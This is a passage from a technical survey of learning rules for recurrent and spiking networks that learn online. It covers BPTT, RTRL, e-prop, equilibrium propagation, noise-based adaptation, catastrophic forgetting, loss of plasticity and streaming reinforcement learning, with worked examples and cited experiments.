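Engineers can provide online learning or neural dynamics alone, but combining them is harder. When a network has state, an error now may be partly due to what a connection did a thousand steps ago, and the learning rule has to calculate how much. Researchers call this temporal credit assignment. The standard solution records everything the network did and then processes the recording in reverse. Most rules for neuromorphic chips do without the recording but compute the gradient less accurately.

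### Backpropagation through time

Consider a network of n leaky units in which every unit connects to every other. Each unit updates its activity by

a_i(t) = (1 − α) a_i(t−1) + α φ(h_i(t))

Here h_i(t) is the unit's total input, which is the sum of W_ij a_j(t−1) over all sending units j plus any outside signal. The function φ is smooth and limits the response, and α sets the leak. With 1 ms steps, α = 0.05 gives roughly the 20 ms neuron described earlier.

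Backpropagation through time treats each time step as another layer of a deep network. It works as follows:

1. The computer runs the network forward for T steps and stores every unit's activity at every step.
2. Starting from the last step, it calculates an error c_i(t) for each unit, which is how much the total loss would change if that unit's activity at step t changed slightly.
3. It moves back one step at a time, using

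   c_i(t) = direct effect on the loss at step t + (1 − α) c_i(t+1) + α Σ_k c_k(t+1) φ′_k(t+1) W_ki

4. For each connection, it multiplies the receiving unit's error by αφ′_i(t) and by the sending unit's stored activity, and adds the results over all T steps. Only then does it change the weights.

A single unit with a(t) = w a(t−1) + x(t) and w = 0.5 illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose it receives an input of 1 at step 1 and nothing afterwards, and should output 1 at step 3. Its activities are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the error at step 3 is −0.75. Each step backward multiplies the error by w, which gives −0.75, −0.375 and −0.1875 for steps 3, 2 and 1. Multiplying each error by the activity one step earlier (0.5, 1 and 0) and adding the products gives a gradient of −0.75, so w should increase.

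Van Gerven lists five objections to this method as a model for physical learning machines. It needs extra machinery for the backward pass, and the network has to keep switching between working and learning. The error formula contains W_ki, the strength of the unit's outgoing connections, so the circuit that carries errors backward needs a copy of every forward weight (the "weight transport problem"). A noisy physical system cannot transmit exact gradients. Perhaps most importantly, in his view, the calculation runs against the arrow of time. Quintana, Perez-Peña and colleagues (2023), in *ETLP*, add that the backward pass delays every update, because no connection can change until the forward pass, the error calculation and the backward pass are complete.

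These are strong objections to building the method into a circuit, but an ordinary computer can still use it to learn online. *A Unified Framework of Online Learning Algorithms for Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marschall, Cho and Savin, 2019), whose framework covers most of the rules below, describes a version that keeps a moving window of the last T steps and produces a gradient at every step. Its updates arrive T steps late, and it does about T times as much arithmetic as processing the stream in separate blocks. A computer could also start a fresh backward pass from the current error at every step, with a similar amount of arithmetic and no delay. Both versions ignore effects that last longer than the window, and in a small test described below, backpropagation with too short a window stalled or diverged.

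### Real-time recurrent learning

Williams and Zipser published the main exact alternative in 1989. Real-time recurrent learning runs forward only. For every unit k and every connection from j to i, it keeps a number M_kij, which is how much unit k's present activity would differ if that weight had been slightly larger all along. At each step it updates these sensitivities by

M_kij(t) = (1 − α) M_kij(t−1) + α φ′_k Σ_l W_kl M_lij(t−1) + [α φ′_i a_j(t−1) if k = i]

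The first term is the part of the old effect that remains in unit k after the leak. The sum is the effect that reaches unit k through other units, and the last term is the weight's immediate effect on the unit it feeds. To get the gradient, the rule multiplies the sensitivity of each unit k by the current error at that unit and adds the products.

In the one-unit example, the sensitivity is 0 at step 1, 1 at step 2 and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 at step 3. Multiplying the last value by the final error gives −0.75 again. The unit did not have to store its past activities, and it could have changed w as soon as the error arrived.

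The two methods agree exactly only if the weights stay fixed during the sequence. If w changes at every step, the stored sensitivity is based partly on old values of w, so the two methods match only in the limit of a small learning rate. *Convergence Analysis of Real-time Recurrent Learning (RTRL)* (2025) shows that, for one class of recurrent networks, the online estimate converges to the true gradient for the whole sequence as the number of steps grows.

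The difficulty is the amount of memory and computation required. A fully connected network of 1,000 units has 10⁶ recurrent weights. Each unit has a sensitivity to each weight, which makes 10⁹ numbers, or 4 gigabytes at four bytes each. Updating each number takes a sum over 1,000 units, so every time step needs about 10¹² operations. The table gives orders of magnitude for this network with a history of 1,000 steps, excluding the weights themselves.

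| Method | Stored numbers | Operations per step | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through time, in separate blocks | nT = 10⁶ | n² = 10⁶ on average | once every 1,000 steps |
| Backpropagation through time, moving window | nT = 10⁶ | n²T = 10⁹ | every step |
| Real-time recurrent learning | n³ = 10⁹ | n⁴ = 10¹² | every step |
| One trace per connection | n² = 10⁶ | n² = 10⁶ | every step |

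Real-time recurrent learning needs a thousand times as much storage as backpropagation and a million times as much arithmetic as backpropagation in blocks. However, its storage does not grow with the length of the history, and *Online learning of long-range dependencies* (2023) notes that online methods can in principle learn dependencies of any length. For this network, real-time recurrent learning and backpropagation would need equal storage for a history of a million steps, or about 17 minutes in steps of 1 ms, but real-time recurrent learning would still do far more arithmetic.

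*Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2023) describes a hybrid method that uses backpropagation within segments of about n steps, where n is the number of units, and carries sensitivities from one segment to the next. This reduces the arithmetic to n³ operations per step, or 10⁹ here, but the network no longer updates fully online. The paper recommends the hybrid for jobs that don't need fully online updates, such as training language models.

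Real-time recurrent learning, the exact method, would be hard to run even on a chip with enough memory. Ellenberger, Haider and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backpropagation through space, time and the brain* that its sensitivities relate every unit to every connection, including distant ones. So although the method doesn't have to work backward through time, its calculation is not local.

### One trace per connection

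The simplest local approximation deletes the sum over other units from the sensitivity equation. A weight then affects only the unit it feeds, so all the sensitivities with k ≠ i stay at zero. A single trace remains for each connection:

B_ij(t) = (1 − α) B_ij(t−1) + α φ′_i a_j(t−1)

At each step the rule multiplies this quantity, called an eligibility trace, by an error for the receiving unit and uses the product to change the weight. Murray's random-feedback local online learning (RFLO), from 2019, has this form. It sends the output errors back through fixed random weights, so the circuit doesn't need copies of the forward weights.

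The rule ignores every effect that passes through another unit, or back into the same unit through a recurrent weight. In the one-unit example, which has no leak, only the activity at step 2 contributes, and the gradient is −0.375, which has the right sign but half the right size.

A trace for each of a million connections takes about as much memory as 1,000 steps of recorded activity, so this approximation does not save storage for short histories. Its advantages are that the trace never grows, each weight can change immediately, and the numbers needed for the change are already at the connection. A network with fewer connections needs proportionally less storage for traces.

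### Surrogate gradients and e-prop

Spikes add another problem. A neuron below threshold emits nothing, and a slightly higher voltage usually still produces nothing. The derivative of the output with respect to the voltage is therefore zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite, and gradient descent has nothing to follow. A surrogate gradient replaces this derivative with a smooth or triangular function during learning. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, use

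ψ = (0.3 / v_th) × max(0, 1 − |v − A| / v_th)

where A is the neuron's current threshold and v_th its baseline value. If both equal 1, a neuron at v = 0.8 gets a slope of 0.24 and a neuron at v = 0 gets none. The rule therefore changes connections onto neurons that were close to firing or had just crossed the threshold. A surrogate gradient substitutes one factor of the gradient and leaves out none of the routes by which a weight can act. Nobody should call the result the true gradient, but for spiking neurons the true gradient is useless anyway.

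Bellec and colleagues combine surrogates with traces in a method called e-prop. They prove that the gradient for a recurrent network can be written as

dE/dW_ij = Σ_t L_i(t) e_ij(t)

where E is the loss, e_ij is an eligibility trace that depends only on the two neurons at the connection, and L_i is a learning signal for the receiving neuron. For a simple leaky neuron, the trace is ψ_i times a running total of the sending neuron's spikes, which decays by about 5 per cent each millisecond. Apart from the surrogate, this formula is exact if L_i(t) measures everything that neuron i's spike will do to the loss. Some of that happens through later spikes in other neurons, which haven't occurred yet. E-prop therefore counts only the spike's direct effect on the network's output and drops its effects through other neurons.

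This omission can make learning impossible. Suppose a recurrent network connects to the output only through a further layer of spiking neurons. Spikes in the recurrent network then have no direct effect on the output, so a version of e-prop that uses the true output weights sends the recurrent neurons no learning signal. Bellec and colleagues built such a network and found that backpropagation through time could learn the task but this version of e-prop could not. Sending errors through random weights to every neuron gives the recurrent neurons a learning signal, but that signal may be inaccurate.

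Neurons that store information for long enough make up for some of what e-prop drops. In one task, a simulated rodent passed visual cues on its left and right and later had to turn toward the side with more of them. Each trial lasted 2,250 ms, and the learning signal appeared only in the final 150 ms, at least 1,050 ms after the last cue. A trace with a 20 ms time constant would have shrunk by a factor of more than 10²² by then. Bellec and colleagues gave some neurons an adaptive threshold, which rises after each spike and recovers slowly, and this adds a slowly decaying part to their traces. At the slowest decay the paper reports, 0.05 per cent per millisecond, about 59 per cent of this slow part would remain after 1,050 ms, ignoring a small correction. With these neurons, e-prop learned the task somewhat more slowly than backpropagation through time, which also failed to learn it without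 them.

This is a good reason to want slow internal state in a network that learns online, because the same variable that stores a cue also helps assign credit for it. It doesn't justify using spikes, since e-prop also worked on long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a conventional design with built-in memory cells. The method came close to backpropagation's performance on a speech-recognition benchmark, and in the Atari game Fishing Derby it matched reference methods that trained LSTM networks offline. *Astrocyte-gated multi-timescale plasticity for online continual learning in deep spiking neural networks*, a more recent paper, builds on e-prop and uses the same division into a learning signal and a local trace.

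### Three-factor rules

E-prop is a three-factor rule, with the learning signal as the third factor. Older three-factor rules usually broadcast one reward signal δ to the whole network and change each weight by η δ e_ij. They replace the neuron-specific part of the gradient with a correlation between activity and reward, and Bellec and colleagues say the resulting estimates are very noisy. The reinforcement learning version of e-prop multiplies the trace e_ij by a signal specific to the receiving neuron before applying the reward signal, so the same reward can change the weights of two neurons with similar activity differently.

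Chip designers simplify further. In *Online Few-shot Gesture Learning on a Neuromorphic Processor*, Stewart, Orchard and colleagues (2020) leave out the effect of a neuron's own resets on its later voltage, which they say makes little difference when neurons fire rarely. Later designers derived another such rule for Intel's Loihi 2. Quintana and colleagues remove the error from the hidden layers. Their rule sends each hidden neuron the correct label through fixed random weights, as a rough stand-in for the sign of the error, so the neuron doesn't have to wait for the network's answer. But no part of the hidden-layer update shrinks when the answer is right, so the hidden layers' weights keep changing after the network has learned the example.

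### Equilibrium propagation

Some networks settle into a steady state when their input stays constant. Scellier and Bengio (2017), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, use this settling to calculate gradients without a separate circuit for errors. The network first settles with no information about the target. A small force of strength β then pulls the output toward the target, and the network settles again. Each weight changes according to the difference between the two states. In a typical network of this kind, the rule for a connection is

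ΔW_ij ∝ (1/β) (s_i s_j after the pull − s_i s_j before it)

where s_i and s_j are the activities of the two units it joins.

A network with one weight shows why this works. Let its energy be ½s² − wxs, so that the unit settles at s = wx, the lowest point. Adding the pull β × ½(s − y)² toward a target y moves that point to s = (wx + βy)/(1 + β). The difference between the two states, multiplied by x and divided by β, is

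x (y − wx) / (1 + β)

Gradient descent on the squared error would give x(y − wx), which is 0.5 when w = 0.5, x = 1 and y = 1. With β = 0.1, the unit moves from 0.5 to about 0.545, and the rule gives about 0.455. A smaller β makes the rule more accurate, but it also makes the unit's movement smaller and harder to measure. This trade-off is difficult on an analog chip because the rule multiplies any noise in the measured movement by ten at β = 0.1 and by a hundred at β = 0.01.

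Ernoult, Grollier and colleagues (2019) prove a stronger result in *Updates of Equilibrium Prop Match Gradients of Backprop Through Time*. As the network moves from the first steady state toward the second, its updates match those of backpropagation through time step by step, even though equilibrium propagation runs forward in time. *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets* states that this match requires β to approach zero and the network to have settled before the pull begins; under those conditions, the rule drops no part of the gradient.

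However, the rule does not solve the problem of learning from a stream. The theorem requires a static input, and *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) states that the data in this comparison do not depend on time. A network could use the rule online if each observation stayed constant long enough for the network to settle twice, but it would learn nothing about the order of the observations. Each connection also has to store its value from before the pull, and the energy function requires the connections from i to j and from j to i to have the same strength. The rule is still attractive for physical devices, some of which already run it, because a device's own physics brings it to the two states.

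### Estimating future errors from present ones

Ellenberger and colleagues tackle changing inputs directly. Their method, Generalized Latent Equilibrium, starts from an energy function. This function adds up, over all neurons, the squared mismatch between the voltage a neuron is heading for and the voltage its inputs call for, and it also includes the network's output error. From it they derive equations for the neurons and for learning. The resulting error signals closely resemble those in the exact gradient equations for continuous time. The exact equations, however, contain an average over future errors, with weights that decay over a time constant τ, and no physical circuit can calculate that in real time. In its place, Generalized Latent Equilibrium has

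x(t) + τ dx/dt

which estimates what a signal will be τ from now if it keeps changing at its present rate. Biological neurons can do something similar, because their output may depend on how fast their voltage is rising as well as on its level. Every neuron and connection then works only with present, local quantities, and learning never needs a separate phase.

For a sine wave of angular frequency ω, the estimate has exactly the same timing as the true average over the future, but a different size. For simple leaky neurons, it is too large by a factor of 1 + ω²τ², which is 1.25 when ωτ = 0.5, 2 when ωτ = 1 and 10 when ωτ = 3. These factors multiply from layer to layer, so at ωτ = 1 four layers would exaggerate the error 16-fold. Ellenberger and colleagues argue that the errors keep the correct sign, and that slow neurons mainly need to learn slow signals, so a small learning rate averages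 out the fast ones. They also say that networks with varied time constants learn well even where the approximation is poor.

In one test, a chain of two leaky neurons had to learn the weights and time constants of a second chain with the same structure but different settings. The method succeeded quickly. Ordinary backpropagation, which ignores the neurons' delays when it sends errors back, failed. Backpropagation through time succeeded with a long enough window but stalled or diverged with shorter ones. These results support the central idea, though a chain of two neurons is about the easiest network in which timing matters.

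The method still needs backward connections that match the forward weights. Ellenberger and colleagues point to several proposed local rules that could learn this match. *A Variational Latent Equilibrium for Learning in Neuronal Circuits* (Brandt, Haider and colleagues, 2026) has since given the method a firmer mathematical basis by deriving the exact continuous-time gradients from a single energy function. The equations become fully local only after a few modifications, so local learning is still an approximation here too.

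### Ornstein-Uhlenbeck adaptation

A system can also learn without calculating errors at all. It can vary its own parameters at random and keep the variations that earn more reward. García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2024), in *Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Adaptation as a Mechanism for Learning in Brains and Machines*, write such a rule as three equations:

dθ_i = λ (μ_i − θ_i) dt + σ dW_i
dμ_i = η δ (θ_i − μ_i) dt
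dν = ρ (r − ν) dt

θ_i is a parameter, μ_i is its current mean, and W_i here stands for random noise instead of a weight. The noise pushes each parameter away from its mean while λ pulls it back, a pattern known as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. ν is a running average of the reward r, and δ = r − ν is the difference between the present reward and that average. If reward is higher than usual while θ_i is above its mean, the mean rises. If reward is lower than usual, the mean falls.

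On average, this rule follows the gradient of the reward. Suppose that near the current means, the reward increases with θ_i at a rate g_i. The deviations θ_i − μ_i average zero and have variance σ²/2λ. The other parameters' deviations are independent and cancel out on average, so the average of δ times the deviation is g_i σ²/2λ. If the running average ν moves slowly compared with the noise, μ_i therefore changes at an average rate of η g_i σ²/2λ.

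Van Gerven used this rule in the particle demonstration described earlier. The particle's position p and velocity v follow

dp = v dt
dv = (−0.5 v + u) dt + 0.1 dW

where u is the force from the network and W is again random noise. The two neurons have states α that follow

dα = τ⁻¹ (−α + A s(α + b) + B y) dt + 0.01 dW
u = tanh(Cα)

Here y contains the particle's position and velocity, and s is a sigmoid function. The network has 14 parameters to learn: the two time constants, the two biases b and the entries of A, B and C. The reward is −0.9p² − 0.1u², which penalises distance from the target and, less heavily, large forces. With λ = 2, σ = 0.1, η = 5 and ρ = 2, each parameter typically differs from its mean by about 0.05. The time constants began at one and all other parameters began at zero. The whole run, including learning, lasted 300 simulated seconds.

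The rule uses only the immediate reward, so the deviations also have to serve as its memory. A deviation decays with a time constant of 1/λ, here half a second. After two seconds less than 2 per cent of it remains, so the rule can hardly credit it for a reward that arrives then. García Fernández and colleagues list delayed rewards and catastrophic forgetting among the unsolved problems.

Their tests used between one and six parameters. In the most realistic test, the rule learned six weights for predicting the temperature in a Hungarian city a day ahead, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.871 with the actual temperatures. The task was not very demanding, because most of the prediction came from the current temperature. They also replaced the fluctuating parameters with their final means before testing, which froze the weights. Otherwise, the rule never stops exploring. They regard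 this as an advantage because it lets the system respond when conditions change, but in a stable setting the constant fluctuation reduces performance somewhat.

Van Gerven writes that the rule was effective in low-dimensional linear systems such as the particle, but that large nonlinear control problems will probably need other forms of noise-based learning.

### Noise and the number of parameters

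Every parameter varies at once, but there is only one reward, so to learn whether a change in θ_i helped, the system has to separate its effect from the effects of all the other changes.

Suppose there are N parameters with independent random deviations ξ_k of variance s², and the reward changes by Σ_k g_k ξ_k. A single trial estimates the slope for parameter i as

(Σ_k g_k ξ_k) ξ_i / s²

The average of this estimate is exactly g_i, but each other parameter k adds g_k² to its variance. For normally distributed noise, the expected squared error of the whole gradient estimate is N + 1 times the squared length of the true gradient.

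With 14 parameters, averaging 15 independent trials reduces the error in the gradient estimate to about the size of the gradient. With the 10⁶ weights of the 1,000-unit network, reaching the same relative error takes about a million trials. At van Gerven's settings, the parameters fluctuate fast enough to give roughly two independent trials a second, so this would take nearly six days. Faster noise would shorten the time if the reward could respond quickly enough.

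A system can learn without stopping to average if it makes many very small changes, so that their errors cancel. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the best step gives about 1/(N + 2) of the improvement from exact gradient descent, where N is the number of parameters. Problems that depend on only a few combinations of parameters are easier. Adding noise to the neurons' inputs instead of the parameters can also help, because a network with 1,000 neurons and a million parameters then has 1,000 noise sources instead of a million. In tasks that unfold over time, however, each step adds another 1,000 random values, so after 1,000 steps there are a million and the advantage is gone.

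Backpropagation computes the slope of the error with respect to every weight in one backward pass, which takes about as much arithmetic as running the network forward. This large advantage explains why the local rules above are designed to preserve some information about which neuron caused the error.

### Gradient accuracy and performance

The natural way to compare approximate rules is to measure how closely their updates align with the exact gradient. An alignment of 1 means two updates point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Marschall and colleagues measured alignment for several rules on two artificial tasks. In one, the correct output depended on inputs 6 and 10 steps earlier. In the other, the network had to copy the output of a random recurrent network with 32 inputs.

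Unbiased online recurrent optimization (UORO) compresses the full table of sensitivities into random estimates that are correct on average. Its mean alignment with real-time recurrent learning was only 0.043 on the first task and 0.084 on the second, yet it trained the network effectively. Kernel RNN learning (KeRNL), which uses one trace per connection and estimates how each unit influences the others, had much higher alignment but did worse on the first task. Marschall and colleagues suggest that random errors cancel over many updates, while errors from dropping part of the gradient keep biasing the updates in the same direction.

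RFLO learned surprisingly well even though it drops everything that passes through recurrent connections. Marschall and colleagues think it learns to use whatever traces of earlier inputs the network already holds, rather than learning to remember. To check this, they started networks with different kinds of recurrent weights. Networks whose activity naturally preserved past inputs learned the task, and those whose activity lost them quickly did not. The experiment was needed to find out when the dropped terms matter, because the equation for RFLO shows only what the rule leaves out.

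A chip designer can use the mathematics to work out how much memory and arithmetic a rule needs, whether its signals are available where the hardware needs them, and sometimes which tasks it cannot learn. The mathematics does not predict how well a rule will perform in a large network. For example, sending errors back through random weights takes little computation, is local, and works well in small networks. But Bellec and colleagues note that it has fallen short of backpropagation in deep networks on difficult image-classification tasks, and they expect the random version of e-prop to have similar trouble in deep spiking networks.

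## Simulation experiments on networks that keep learning

Most simulation experiments on continual learning use ordinary backpropagation instead of the local rules above. They have shown both catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity. Psychologists described catastrophic forgetting in the 1980s and loss of plasticity around 2000, but thorough tests of plasticity in modern deep networks are recent.

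### Forgetting and its remedies

In a typical forgetting experiment, a network learns several tasks in turn and is then tested again on the earlier ones. Safa (2024), in *Continual Learning with Hebbian Plasticity in Sparse and Predictive Coding Networks*, trained one-layer networks on images of the digit 0, then only on images of the digit 1, and so on up to 9. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) lists two immediate causes of forgetting. One is the conflict between old and new gradients described earlier. The other is classifier drift, in which learning a new class also moves the final layer's boundaries between the old ones.

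Two weights are enough to compare the main remedies. Suppose an old task has the loss ½(w₁ − 1)² and a new task has the loss ½(w₁ + w₂)². After the old task the weights are (1, 0). Gradient descent on the new loss changes both weights equally and stops at (0.5, −0.5), which raises the old loss from 0 to 0.125. Yet (1, −1) would have satisfied both tasks, and each remedy finds it:

- Replay mixes old examples into the training data, which adds the old loss to the new one.
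- A penalty on important weights adds a term such as 5(w₁ − 1)², because the old task depended on w₁ but not on w₂.
- Separation freezes w₁ and lets only w₂ learn.

The remedies have different drawbacks. Replay needs memory for old examples, or a second network that generates imitations of them and must itself keep learning. *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026) reports that penalty methods typically store frozen copies of earlier models. Separation uses up part of the network for each task or makes the network grow. For example, a system for Intel's Loihi 2 chip adds a stored prototype for a new class. The paper also cites evidence that some methods need more weight updates than retraining from scratch, which defeats much of their purpose. In its own analysis of a linear model, freezing most weights causes less forgetting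 than updating all of them when successive tasks have similar solutions.

When each example arrives only once, a common approach is to keep a small buffer of past examples and train on a few of them alongside each new batch. Wu, Wang and Lin (2026), in *From Generic to Dedicated*, change the optimiser instead. Their method, SPIN, keeps a fast copy of the weights, φ, and a slow copy, θ. In its simplest form it repeats three steps:

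x = (1 − β)φ + βθ
φ ← φ − γ∇L(x)
θ ← θ + α(φ − θ)

The fast copy adapts to new data, and the slow copy absorbs those changes gradually. Because the gradient comes from a point between the two copies, old knowledge influences each update even without a buffer. Wu and colleagues report consistent gains when they add SPIN to several existing methods. SPIN still uses gradient descent, though it needs memory for two sets of weights.

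Safa's digit experiment tested a more brain-like remedy, sparse coding. In a sparse coding network, only a few units respond to each input, and a Hebbian rule changes only the connections of active units. Different digits therefore tend to use partly separate sets of weights. This network kept much more of its accuracy than the plain one-layer network did. But that baseline was very weak, so the result does not show that sparse coding works better than replay or penalties.

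### Loss of plasticity

Dohare and colleagues designed a test, Continual ImageNet, to measure how well a network learns, apart from how well it remembers. They took 1,000 classes of images from ImageNet, a standard collection, and formed about half a million pairs, each a small task such as telling cats from houses. The network trains on 1,200 images for each task and then classifies 200 new ones. It never has to recall an earlier pair. The tasks are equally hard on average, so a long decline in accuracy means that the network is learning less well.

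Training on each task took 250 passes through its images, or 3,000 weight updates, for a total of six million updates over 2,000 tasks. Ordinary networks classified up to 88 per cent of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy was near or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Adjusting the step size changed when the decline began but did not prevent it.

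Three other problems gave similar results. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the network kept training on the old classes as new ones arrived, which again kept the test of plasticity separate from forgetting. In Online Permuted MNIST, each task scrambled the pixels of 60,000 handwritten digits in a new way, and the network saw each image once and updated after each one. The third problem used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, to make a simulated four-legged "ant" walk.

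| Problem | What changed | Ordinary training | Continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual ImageNet | a new pair of classes for each task | up to 88% on early tasks, near or below a linear network by task 2,000 | kept its accuracy over 5,000 tasks |
| CIFAR-100 | five more classes at a time, up to 100 | better than a freshly trained network up to 40 classes, 5% worse at 100 | no loss, 76.13% at the end |
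| Online Permuted MNIST | a new scrambling of the pixels, up to 800 times | accuracy rose, then fell steadily | no decline |
| Simulated ant | floor friction, every 2 million steps | got worse over successive changes | little or no loss, with a penalty on large weights |

The ant failed even when friction stayed constant. PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing every episode. Dohare and colleagues blame both forgetting and loss of plasticity, because the agent lost a good way of walking and then could not relearn it. Researchers usually stop such experiments after 3 million steps, so they would not have seen the collapse.

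Inside the networks, three things changed as learning got worse. Some units died: they output zero for every example, so their gradients vanished and their incoming weights stopped changing. On Permuted MNIST up to 25 per cent of units were dead after 800 tasks at one step size. The average weight also grew, which tends to slow gradient descent. And the units became redundant, which Dohare and colleagues measure by the effective rank of a layer's activity:

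effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

where p_k is the share of the kth singular value, roughly the strength of one independent pattern in the layer's activity. Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97 per cent of the total and the other three have 1 per cent each, the effective rank is about 1.2, so the layer does little more than a single unit could.

A new network with small random weights has none of these problems. Continual backpropagation therefore keeps making small parts of the network new again. After each ordinary update, it does the following:

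1. It updates a running measure of each hidden unit's usefulness, u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w_out|, where h is the unit's output and w_out are its outgoing weights.
2. It looks for the least useful unit among those that have existed for some minimum number of updates.
3. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit does not disturb the network's output.
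4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a while, since a unit with no outgoing weights would otherwise count as useless.

The method rarely replaces units. In the last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, with 512 units and a replacement rate of 10⁻⁵, it replaced one unit about every 200 updates. On Permuted MNIST, it left almost no dead units, stopped the weights from growing and kept the effective rank high.

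Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting plasticity requires a random component. Their results only partly support this. On Continual ImageNet, performance kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks with L2 regularisation, a simple penalty on large weights, and no injected randomness. The penalty worked less well on Permuted MNIST, where units kept dying, and in the ant experiment, where the weights became too small for the network to settle on a good way of walking. Randomness clearly helped in these two cases, but the experiments do not show that every network needs it.

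### Rival explanations and newer tests

In Continual ImageNet, Dohare and colleagues also helped the network by resetting its output layer at the start of each task, which, as they acknowledge, signaled that the task had changed. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) removed this reset and ran 2,000 tasks. The paper attributes loss of plasticity to the loss surface becoming flat in most directions, which leaves gradient descent few useful ways to move.

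Other researchers emphasise different mechanisms. *SingularClip* (2026) includes a shrinking effective learning rate among the causes. In some normalised networks, doubling every weight leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, so each update changes the weights by only a quarter as much relative to their size. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) attributes the problem to activation functions that treat positive and negative inputs differently, because training then keeps pushing units' total inputs downward. With ReLU, a unit whose input stays below zero is dead. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) examines duplicated units. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so ordinary gradient descent cannot separate them, but continual backpropagation can.

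These accounts may describe different parts of one process. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) proposes a single target for keeping a network able to learn, which is that each layer should neither stretch nor shrink small changes in its input. Small differences between remedies are hard to interpret. When *Asymmetric Activations* repeated one of its own settings with the same seed, one measure failed its reproduction test on Continual ImageNet, although the repeat on Permuted MNIST matched the original run.

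Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that the benchmarks exaggerate loss of plasticity by changing tasks abruptly. They gave handwritten digits random labels and replaced all the labels at each new task. An ordinary network's training accuracy fell from 100 per cent to chance within 50 tasks. When they blended the old labels into the new ones in steps of 2 per cent, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. They also prove that gradient descent can follow a moving solution if each change is small enough, the loss surface is bowl-shaped around the solution, and training settles after every change.

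However, besides slowing the change, their blending may erase the old labelling rather than turn it gradually into the new one, because halfway through, the network is learning to give every label the same probability. Their other method mixes examples from the old and new tasks, which is a form of replay. In an experiment by Dohare and colleagues, the inputs changed slowly, with one bit flipping at a time, but the networks' error still rose over 3 million examples. Those networks had only five hidden units, so they may not be representative.

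Language models provide a larger test. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting word embeddings, on eight languages in rotation. Each language got 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) at a time. After every cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, measured how quickly it learned, and threw the copy away. All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, though larger ones lasted longer and first improved. The decline began after about

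T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. With the unrounded exponent, the formula puts the start at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and about 80 trillion for one with 100 billion. The second figure is very uncertain because such a model would be more than 300 times larger than any in the experiment.

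The three smaller models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested on a constant mixture of all eight languages also became worse at learning. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its performance on the first test after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. Abrupt changes may therefore speed up the loss, but it also happens without them. The researchers also measured weight growth, inactive units and the behaviour of attention heads, which select which earlier words the model uses. None of these measurements explained the decline in every model. The researchers describe the effect as relatively small, so it is not a reason to expect that large language models will soon stop learning.

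Resetting units does not always help. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), continual backpropagation generally failed to improve on its base method in simulated robot tasks that changed continually. The paper suggests that forgetting was the limiting problem. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) eliminated loss of plasticity on several tasks by storing past examples and processing them with a Transformer, the type of network behind language models. They did this without resets, penalties or changes to backpropagation. They suspect that in-context learning made the network less dependent on changing its weights.

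### Reinforcement learning without stored experience

Continual ImageNet tests continual learning but not online learning, since the network goes through each task's images 250 times. Streaming reinforcement learning is a stricter test, in which an agent learns from each step of experience and then discards it. Most deep reinforcement learning systems instead store thousands or millions of steps and train on batches of them, partly because early attempts to learn from a stream were unstable.

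Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, measured how much these systems depend on storage. They cut the memory of three standard methods to a single step and ran two older streaming methods with deep networks. Across 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, typical performance was close to that of a random agent, even though they chose the best of 30 settings for each task. The standard methods learned again with large enough buffers.

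Their remedy, Stream-X, has changed since 2024. The current version adds three things to older methods that use eligibility traces. It rescales observations and rewards to a standard range. It normalises the activity in each layer and starts with few connections. And it limits the size of every update:

v ← max(βv, |u|)
w ← w + αu/v

where u is the change that the learning rule proposes for a weight. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to v to avoid division by zero.) If the proposals are 1, 1, 100 and 1, and β = 0.9, the weight moves by α, α, α and then α/90. One freak observation therefore can't ruin the network, although learning stays slow for about 40 steps after it. A large batch would have averaged the freak observation with many ordinary ones, which is why batch methods can do without this protection.

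With one group of settings for each algorithm, Stream-X often matched the batch methods. Elsayed and colleagues then tested it on a version of the changing-friction ant in which the floor alternated between high and very low grip every 2 million steps, with no signal to the agent. Each time a grip level returned, the streaming agent did at least as well as it had the time before. SAC, which has a buffer of a million steps, collapsed after the first change and did not recover. Old experience in the buffer may explain the collapse but not the failure to recover, because new experience would have replaced it. Elsayed and colleagues compared streaming with ordinary PPO and SAC, so the experiment doesn't show whether it does better than PPO with continual backpropagation.

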